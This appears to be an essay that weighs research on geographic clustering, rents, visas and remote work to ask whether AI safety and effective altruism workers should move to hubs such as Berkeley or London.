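Writers need little equipment, so they have a less obvious reason than inventors to live near their competitors. In *London calling*, Mitchell (2019) followed prominent British and Irish authors born between 1700 and 1925 and found that they were about 12% more productive per year while living in London. Authors showed no such gain while living in smaller literary centres. Those who went to London seem to have been, if anything, less productive than those who didn't, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that the city attracted more productive authors.

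New York had a similar effect on American authors. *Manhattan Transfer* (Kuld, Mitchell and Hellmanzik, 2024) recorded where 471 of them lived in each year of their careers between 1850 and 2000. Living in New York raised an author's chance of publishing in a given period by five percentage points, or 15–20% of the average. The gain was largest for authors in their twenties and thirties, and it faded after 10 to 15 years in the city. Moving to other large cities had no effect on an author's chance of publishing.

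That is close to what Graham would predict, and it fits his advice that people can leave later. But the gain came immediately after the move, too soon for the city to have improved anyone's writing. Access to publishers seems a more likely cause. Upton Sinclair wrote a novel in a cabin in Quebec in 1900, then went back to New York, where he tried four publishers and ended up publishing it himself. Kuld and colleagues accept that some authors may have moved because they already had a promising manuscript. They found no rise in publications before the move, but publication counts don't include unpublished manuscripts.

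*Geographic clustering and productivity* (Borowiecki, 2013) found an even larger gain among composers. Borowiecki studied 116 prominent composers born between 1750 and 1899, and used the distance from each man's birthplace to Paris, Vienna or London to predict whether he would live there. Travel was slow and expensive, so a composer born nearby was more likely to go, whatever his talent. Composers wrote about one additional important work for every three years they lived in one of these cities, when the average composer wrote a little over two in that time. Borowiecki calls the results tentative. A boy born near Vienna may also have had better teachers, in which case the estimate would include the benefit of that teaching as well as the effect of living there as an adult.

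All three studies have the same weakness as Graham's example of the Impressionists, because they include only people who became prominent enough to appear in reference books. They leave out the hundreds who moved to London, wrote nothing anyone remembers and went home. So the figures may describe only how a hub affects people who are going to succeed, and newcomers can't know whether they will.

### Scientists who lost their colleagues

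Graham thought mathematicians and physicists needed only a good department, not a great city. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. The dismissals provide a test of whether even the department matters, because some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed.

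Waldinger (2009) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. When the Nazis dismissed scientists, Göttingen, Graham's own example of a mathematical centre, lost Emmy Noether and Richard Courant. Waldinger found no sign that scientists who lost colleagues published less or worse work, even when those colleagues were outstanding. This is evidence against the idea that having good colleagues nearby makes people more productive.

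But in the same draft, Waldinger found strong effects among co-authors. Another version of the study, *Peer Effects in Science*, similarly reports that professors depended on the quality of their co-author network but not on that of their department. According to Clarivate's summary of Waldinger's work, however, PhD students in the damaged departments did worse on several measures, including publishing their dissertation in a top journal and finding a good job.

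The scientists who stayed may have gained promotions or laboratory space from the dismissals, which could hide some of the loss. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that established researchers need to be surrounded by brilliant people. They seem to need a few particular collaborators, who can be somewhere else, but a student doesn't have those collaborators yet.

### After people leave

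Graham thinks people can leave once they have found their problems and their peers. The closest evidence is about wages. *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (De la Roca and Puga, 2016) used Spanish administrative records to follow workers as they changed jobs and cities. People in big cities earned more straight away, and their pay then grew faster because a year of experience there raised it more than a year elsewhere. When they left, they lost the immediate premium but kept the value of the experience. More able workers gained the most.

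In Spain, workers in bigger cities had not started out more able. But in *The urban wage premium in Finland*, Bratu and Lyytikäinen (2024) found that an important reason for higher pay in big cities was that more able workers tended to live there. After they accounted for this, pay still rose with city size, but by less than 2% when a city's size doubled. Workers who left Helsinki kept only part of the wage benefit of their experience there.

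These results suggest that spending a few years in a hub is more sensible than staying away or staying forever, but they don't quite test Graham's claim. A higher wage in Seville after five years in Madrid shows that a worker learned something an employer would pay for, but it is little evidence of whether the worker and their friends in Madrid stay in touch. Waldinger's findings on co-authors are better evidence on that point.

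### Working at a distance

Collaborators can work together online, but they may be less likely to produce breakthroughs that way. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared teams in one place with teams spread across cities, using 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. The spread-out teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs across fields, periods and team sizes. The study identified breakthroughs by whether later work cited a paper instead of the older papers it built on. Remote collaborators tended to share the technical work at the end of a project, and less often came up with the idea together.

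The sample is enormous, but the teams were not randomly assigned to work together or apart. Some projects spread across cities because they need many hospitals or telescopes, and those projects may have been unlikely to overturn existing ideas wherever people worked. Even so, the division of labour is plausible and fits Graham's remark about bandwidth.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings a few blocks apart. Before the pandemic, engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more written comments on their code than engineers with a teammate in the other building. Most of the gap disappeared when everyone began working from home, which suggests that sitting together had caused it.

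Engineers who sat together gave each other more feedback but wrote less code, and the senior ones, who did much of the teaching, lost the most output. So a junior engineer has good reason to want a desk near a senior one, while the senior engineer may have good reason to stay at home. This was only one firm, and comments on code are a rough measure of learning, but the effect is strikingly large given that the alternative was a desk a short walk away. An AI safety researcher who moves to Berkeley but works from home probably gets little of this extra feedback.

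*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) is the only proper experiment of the three. Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, split 1,612 staff by whether their birthdays fell on odd or even dates. One group could work from home two days a week, and the other stayed in the office. Over six months, the hybrid group were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews and promotions over the following two years were no worse.

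Everyone in this trial lived near the office and came in at least three days a week, so it doesn't support remote work in general, though people sometimes cite it that way. It is good evidence that a researcher in London needn't go to the office on Fridays, but it doesn't help someone in Manila decide whether to move to London.

### From patents to AI safety

The results that seem most likely to carry over to AI safety are those that recur in very different groups. Authors in their twenties, PhD students and junior engineers all gained from having the right people nearby. The established scientists showed no measurable loss without them, and the senior engineers got less done when they sat with their teams. A new alignment researcher resembles the people early in their careers in most ways that matter. They need to learn which problems are worth working on and find someone to hire or fund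 them, as a young novelist needed a publisher.

Access of that kind may help the individual without helping the field. If ten people apply for a grant and the one who has had lunch with the funder gets it, moving helped that person, but the same amount of research gets done. We can't tell from the publication records or from career success in Berkeley whether the field gained too.

These studies are harder to apply to AI governance, because none of them covers people whose job is to persuade officials. A policy adviser's audience is in Washington or London for legal reasons, and the evidence on inventors has almost no bearing on whether the adviser should live nearby.

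The most serious difficulty is measuring whether work is better. Economists can count patents, novels or wages, but the result depends on which measure they choose. Among Moretti's inventors, bigger clusters were associated with more patents, but by Wiebe's figures those patents were cited less. AI safety has papers and citations to count too, but its aim is to prevent harm that may never happen, and its researchers disagree about which agendas would help. A hub could make everyone in it write faster while drawing them all towards the same mistaken agenda, and that would count as a success by every measure in these studies.

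A training programme with more good applicants than desks in Berkeley could get some evidence on whether living there improves people's work by assigning the desks by lottery and following both groups for five years. It would still have to decide how to measure the quality of their work.

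## When is it better to work remotely or live elsewhere?

Living elsewhere is usually better for people who already know the colleagues they need and can do their work from a laptop. Others have little choice, because they can't get a visa or afford the rent.

In a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an effective altruist who lives in Sheffield, in the north of England, argued against living in expensive hubs. Several people had urged the author to move to the Bay Area, mostly to work on AI safety, but the author bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000 instead. The flat is within walking distance of the station and about two hours from London by train. The author liked London roughly 50% more than Sheffield, but housing there would have cost three to six times as much.

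### What savings buy

The post argues that people with savings can take more risks with their careers. They can start an organisation that might fail, spend longer looking for the right job, or stop earning for a while to learn something.

Someone starting an alignment project with $30,000 would have a year to find a funder if they lived on $2,500 a month, but less than six months if higher rent added $2,700 a month. One reader moved to Paraguay, saved 80–90% of their earnings, and used consulting profits to get an organisation called Sentinel going before it raised money. But they thought they might have had more impact in the United States if being there had helped them raise more.

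The author also thinks people overestimate what they gain from living in a hub, "especially after the first 1-3 months". Many of the author's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to at most two events a month, and barely talk to anyone when they visit a shared office. A reader replied that 10 or 20 events a year is still a lot.

The figure of one to three months is a personal impression based on several years in Oxford and visits to other hubs. It is plausible for the unwritten information that newcomers pick up over lunch, since the amount is limited. It fits less well with the study of American authors, whose gain from living in New York took 10 to 15 years to fade.

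The post makes exceptions for people early in their careers, people whose team is already in one place, and people who lose motivation or drift from their values without like-minded company. It also makes an exception for people who benefit a lot from hearing local rumours slightly sooner, such as some people in AI safety. These exceptions probably cover most people deciding whether to move for a first job in AI safety. The advice fits an established researcher with two children much better than a recent graduate.

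Readers made three main objections:

- Savings have a ceiling and impact doesn't. People can't save more than they spend, one reader argued, but they might increase their earnings or impact tenfold by moving.
- Few jobs can be done from anywhere. Another reader suspected that most employers expect some time in the office. The author was unsure about this, and admitted that their own job probably couldn't be done from anywhere either.
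- Leaving can be costly. Someone who had spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before going home to Melbourne suspected a large drop in their impact, despite attending one or two conferences a year.

The first objection is right that a tenfold gain is possible, but such gains must be rare. Authors' average gain from living in London was only about 12%. An average can hide a few enormous gains, though, and a founder who meets the right funder may have one. Founders also have the greatest need to live cheaply while they work out what to do. The reader who made this objection accepted that, and the post's author recommends visiting a hub when raising money, so they disagree less about founders than it first seems.

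Living outside a hub is harder in Melbourne than in Sheffield. The person who moved there pointed out that it does less damage if the employers are in the same country and time zone. Someone in Melbourne has to hold meetings with London at an awkward hour, and many employers won't hire that far away, whereas someone in Sheffield can get to a meeting in London by lunchtime.

### A break-even sum

One reader who was spending a few months in San Francisco estimated that it cost about $1,100 a month more than living somewhere in Europe that wasn't a hub. An office membership accounted for more than half of the difference. The reader slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office.

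That comes to $13,200 a year. Whether it is worth paying depends on the value of the person's work, meaning roughly what a well-informed donor would pay for a year of it. If that is $100,000, living in San Francisco has to make the work about 13% better to be worth the money. The reader thought the office had made them much more productive, but couldn't say confidently that the gain was worth $1,100 a month.

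Few people will live that cheaply for long. The median asking rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco was $4,410 in November, up 26% in a year, according to figures from the listings site Zumper reported in *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language newspaper article. *US rents rise for first time in more than three years* (Carbonaro, 2026) put the median in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas at $1,692 in October, though that figure also covers studios and two-bedroom flats.

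Zumper's data lean towards newer and larger buildings (SFist, 2026), so many residents pay less than its figures. Apartment List starts from census figures and tries to correct for this bias. Its *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) put the median one-bedroom rent in San Francisco at $3,478 in June, compared with $1,211 nationally. For homes of all sizes, the median was $2,120 in Oakland, which is next to Berkeley, and $1,379 nationally.

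| Comparison | Extra cost a year | Gain needed if a year's work is worth $100,000 | Gain needed if it is worth $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frugal visitor, including an office | $13,200 | 13% | 4% |
| Oakland, all sizes, June | $8,892 | 9% | 3% |
| San Francisco one-bedroom, June | $27,204 | 27% | 9% |
| San Francisco one-bedroom, November, against large US cities | $32,616 | 33% | 11% |

The last three rows include only rent. An office membership like the visitor's would add at least $6,600 a year, or about seven percentage points in the third column.

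If a hub improved a researcher's work by the same 12% as London did for authors, living in Oakland would be worth it at either value. A one-bedroom flat in San Francisco at November's rent would be worth it only if the researcher's work was worth more than about $270,000 a year. So whether moving is worth it depends heavily on which side of the bay someone lives on and whether they share a flat, which the advice to "move to the Bay" usually leaves out.

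The sum also leaves out pay. Employers in hubs often pay more, so someone who moves to one may lose nothing, although at a nonprofit the donors then cover the extra cost. The July post objected to employers paying people less for doing the same work from a cheaper city, because this rewards living somewhere expensive. A reader who had run a startup replied that a company that values having people in the office should pay them more for coming in. Both positions are reasonable, and the second at least ties the extra pay to something the employer wants.

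(One reader added the risk of nuclear war or an extreme pandemic. If living in a big city in a NATO country raises someone's chance of dying by one percentage point a year, and they value their life at $10 million, they should want $100,000 a year to live there. That would swamp every figure in the table, but one percentage point a year is a very high estimate.)

Rents may not stay at this level. In September 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, responded to what he called a "rent emergency" with six proposed ordinances and more than $30 million. The San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions* reports that the median rent rose 25.6% in a year and that rents had risen faster in 2026 than in any other major American city. Only 2.2% of the city's multifamily housing was vacant and available to rent in June. Mission Local (2026) attributed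 the rise to the AI boom and reported that eviction notices were up 44%.

Lurie signed two tenant laws on 29 October, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Bringing in New Tenant Protections*. One changes how much rent a tenant must owe before a landlord can begin an eviction, and the other requires landlords to show the full price of a home, including fees. The first mostly helps people who already have a lease, and neither does much to help a newcomer find one.

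### Who is allowed to move

For many foreigners, the choice depends first on whether they can get a visa, and only then on rent. The usual American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, and the government issues 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from this cap, which helps some AI safety employers.

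In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. A federal judge blocked it, and in July 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the judge's order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still extended the fee order in September 2026, until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*). The government has also proposed a regulation with a fee of $103,265 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*). The original fee was still blocked in September 2026, but employers couldn't count on it staying blocked. A small nonprofit would probably hesitate to make an offer that might cost another $100,000.

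A Belgian computer science student who compared cities for other effective altruists considered several ways to move to the United States, including the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, a transfer within a company that has an American office, the diversity lottery (about a 0.25% chance per year, by the student's estimate) and marriage to an American. The student concluded that most of these required becoming exceptionally good first.

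Britain's main work visa, the Skilled Worker visa, requires a job offer from a government-licensed sponsor, usually at a salary above a set minimum. Researchers with a strong record can instead apply for a Global Talent visa, which doesn't require a job offer. Sponsorship costs the employer far less than $100,000. So a foreigner with no right to work in either country can often move to London more easily than to the Bay Area, even if the Bay Area would be slightly better for their work.

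### Which jobs need a city

Graham exempted mathematics and physics from his argument about cities because only peers need to appreciate the work and because ability is easy to judge. The table applies the first reason to AI safety by roughly sorting kinds of workers according to whom they depend on, though individual jobs will differ.

| Work | Whom the worker needs | Need for a hub |
|---|---|---|
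| Mathematical theory of alignment | A few collaborators | Low |
| Experiments on openly available models | A small team and, for a beginner, a mentor | Low once trained |
| Research on a company's unreleased models | The company's own team | Usually near its office |
| Testing models for the British government | Colleagues at AISI | London |
| Advising or lobbying officials | Officials and their staff, who change often | High, in a capital |
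| Writing, forecasting and policy research | Readers and a few experts | Low, with visits |
| Starting an organisation or making grants | Many possible funders, staff and applicants | High, at least at the start |
| Organising a local group | The people in that city | That city, whether or not it is a hub |

Graham's second reason mostly doesn't hold for AI safety. Researchers disagree about which agendas would help, so an employer can't rank alignment researchers as confidently as a mathematics department can rank mathematicians. Employers therefore have more reason to rely on trial projects and on recommendations from people they trust. A theorist in Montevideo with two collaborators may do excellent work and still struggle to get hired, because no employer has seen how they approach problems.

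This matters less with experience. A researcher with several good papers and a former supervisor who answers emails no longer has this problem, and can take the low entries in the table at face value. Time zones are still a constraint, though less so for some teams. One reader of the July post works from New Zealand for an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and its staff are flexible about when they meet.

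### Visits, fellowships and shared offices

Someone who doesn't want to move to a hub can visit. The July post suggests going to conferences and spending time in hubs when changing jobs or raising money. The frugal visitor to San Francisco had lived in hubs and in a city with two other effective altruists. They thought a few conferences a year and some initiative online could provide most of the benefit, except in jobs that depend heavily on contacts. The Melbourne reader had tried conferences and found them much worse than regular conversations at the office.

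The two accounts are compatible. Conferences are good for meeting people, and living nearby makes it easier to have the repeated conversations that often lead to working together. A longer visit is probably better than a conference for those conversations. If the July post is right that most of the benefit comes in the first three months, a three-month visit provides most of it without a permanent move.

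Fellowships are the most organised version of such a visit, since they usually give a newcomer a mentor, a desk and some income for a few weeks or months. It is hard to know how well they work, because someone who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Programmes that discussed what would have happened otherwise relied on asking the participants. A fellowship is still one of the cheaper ways to find out whether you like a place, and it reduces the risk of arriving in Berkeley with no access to an office.

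Shared offices can also help people stay where they are. Some effective altruists run temporary "impact hubs" in cheaper places, where people live and work together. These hubs give remote workers some of the company they miss by living elsewhere, but probably little of the access to funders.

Enjoying a week in Berkeley is poor evidence that someone would enjoy living there. An organiser who works at events at Lighthaven, a rationalist conference venue in the city, described a visitor (a composite of several real people) who had a wonderful time at a conference and moved to Berkeley. After the move, he had a job and his dinners were no longer catered. About half of the people he had met lived elsewhere, in places like Austin, Seattle and New York, and those who lived in the Bay Area were busy or an inconvenient train ride away.

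The organiser had made a similar decision, but on a more useful basis. The people the organiser liked best at a gathering in New York were from Boston, so the organiser visited them repeatedly and then moved there in November 2019. The timing was terrible for a social life, but the organiser still considers the move an excellent decision. This suggests asking where the people you actually talked to live.

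### Starting somewhere else

Others have argued that hubs should be located where people already are. The 2022 post that proposed putting effective altruism's American centre on the East Coast also cited the region's wider range of causes and shorter journeys. Flying to Boston or Washington takes about an hour and a half from New York and nearly six hours from San Francisco. The post's guess was that people leaving the Bay Area might save $400 a month on local transport.

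Critics answered that Boston, New York and Washington are not one hub, since people in different cities can't easily meet every week. Oxford and London are much closer together. One critic, who had lived in all three American cities and liked the conclusion, called the reasoning a rationalisation and said that if saving money mattered so much, the post should have recommended the countryside. Another thought a deliberate shift would take weeks or months of the entire staff's time at the main organisations. These objections are strong against moving the centre, but they give a biosecurity researcher little reason to avoid Boston.

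A more modest proposal, posted on LessWrong in 2026, was to open AI safety offices in more cities that already have many technology workers, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. These offices would house new organisations, remote staff and local students. They would mainly benefit mid-career people, who may have a mortgage and a partner with a job and can't move to Berkeley as easily as a new graduate can.

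The proposal listed four arguments against itself:

1. Setting up a good office takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work.
2. A local community struggles to grow without an office, but an office is hard to justify without a community.
3. Offices are expensive, although the author thought AI safety was not generally short of money.
4. New hubs might pull people away from the places where they would do more good.

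The fourth is the most serious, and it depends on who joins. An office in Seattle adds people to the field if it mostly attracts software engineers who would never have left, but it may reduce what its members achieve if most of them were about to move to Berkeley. The organisers could learn a good deal by asking members what they would otherwise have done, though the answers would be self-reports, like those of the training programmes.

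EU citizens can live and work without a visa in Berlin and Amsterdam, which both have shared offices for effective altruists. They also have freedom of movement to Switzerland, and the Belgian student says Anthropic and OpenAI have opened research offices in Zurich. The student estimated that a fairly low-paid software engineer would have about $65,000 a year left after tax and living costs in Zurich, $50,000 in San Francisco, $29,000 in Berlin and $19,000 in London. The San Francisco figure is too high for anyone who wants to live alone, because it is based on total living costs of $49,320, and a one-bedroom flat alone costs $52,920 a year at November's rent.

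### Groupthink, and Oxford

Both the July post and the proposal for more offices claim that concentrating people in one place makes them think alike. The July post supports this only with anecdotes. The proposal makes a better argument, that AI safety workers in Britain and the Bay Area have developed different priorities and the debate between them improves both groups' work.

This is plausible, but it is unclear how much distance matters. An AI safety researcher in Denver may read the same websites and apply to the same funders as one in Berkeley, and could easily end up with the same opinions. Britain also differs from the Bay Area in its institutions, since its largest public employer in the field is a government body rather than a company or a small nonprofit. A new employer with a different purpose might produce more disagreement than ten new offices that share a funder and a reading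 list.

Spreading out also protects the field against the loss of a single institution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It was one of the first academic groups to study the risks of advanced AI, and it helped make Oxford a hub for the field. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already left the university in 2021 and is now in London.

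The 2026 proposal still listed Oxford among the five cities with most of the field's talent. London is about an hour away by train, so a researcher who had lost a job at the institute could look for work there without moving.
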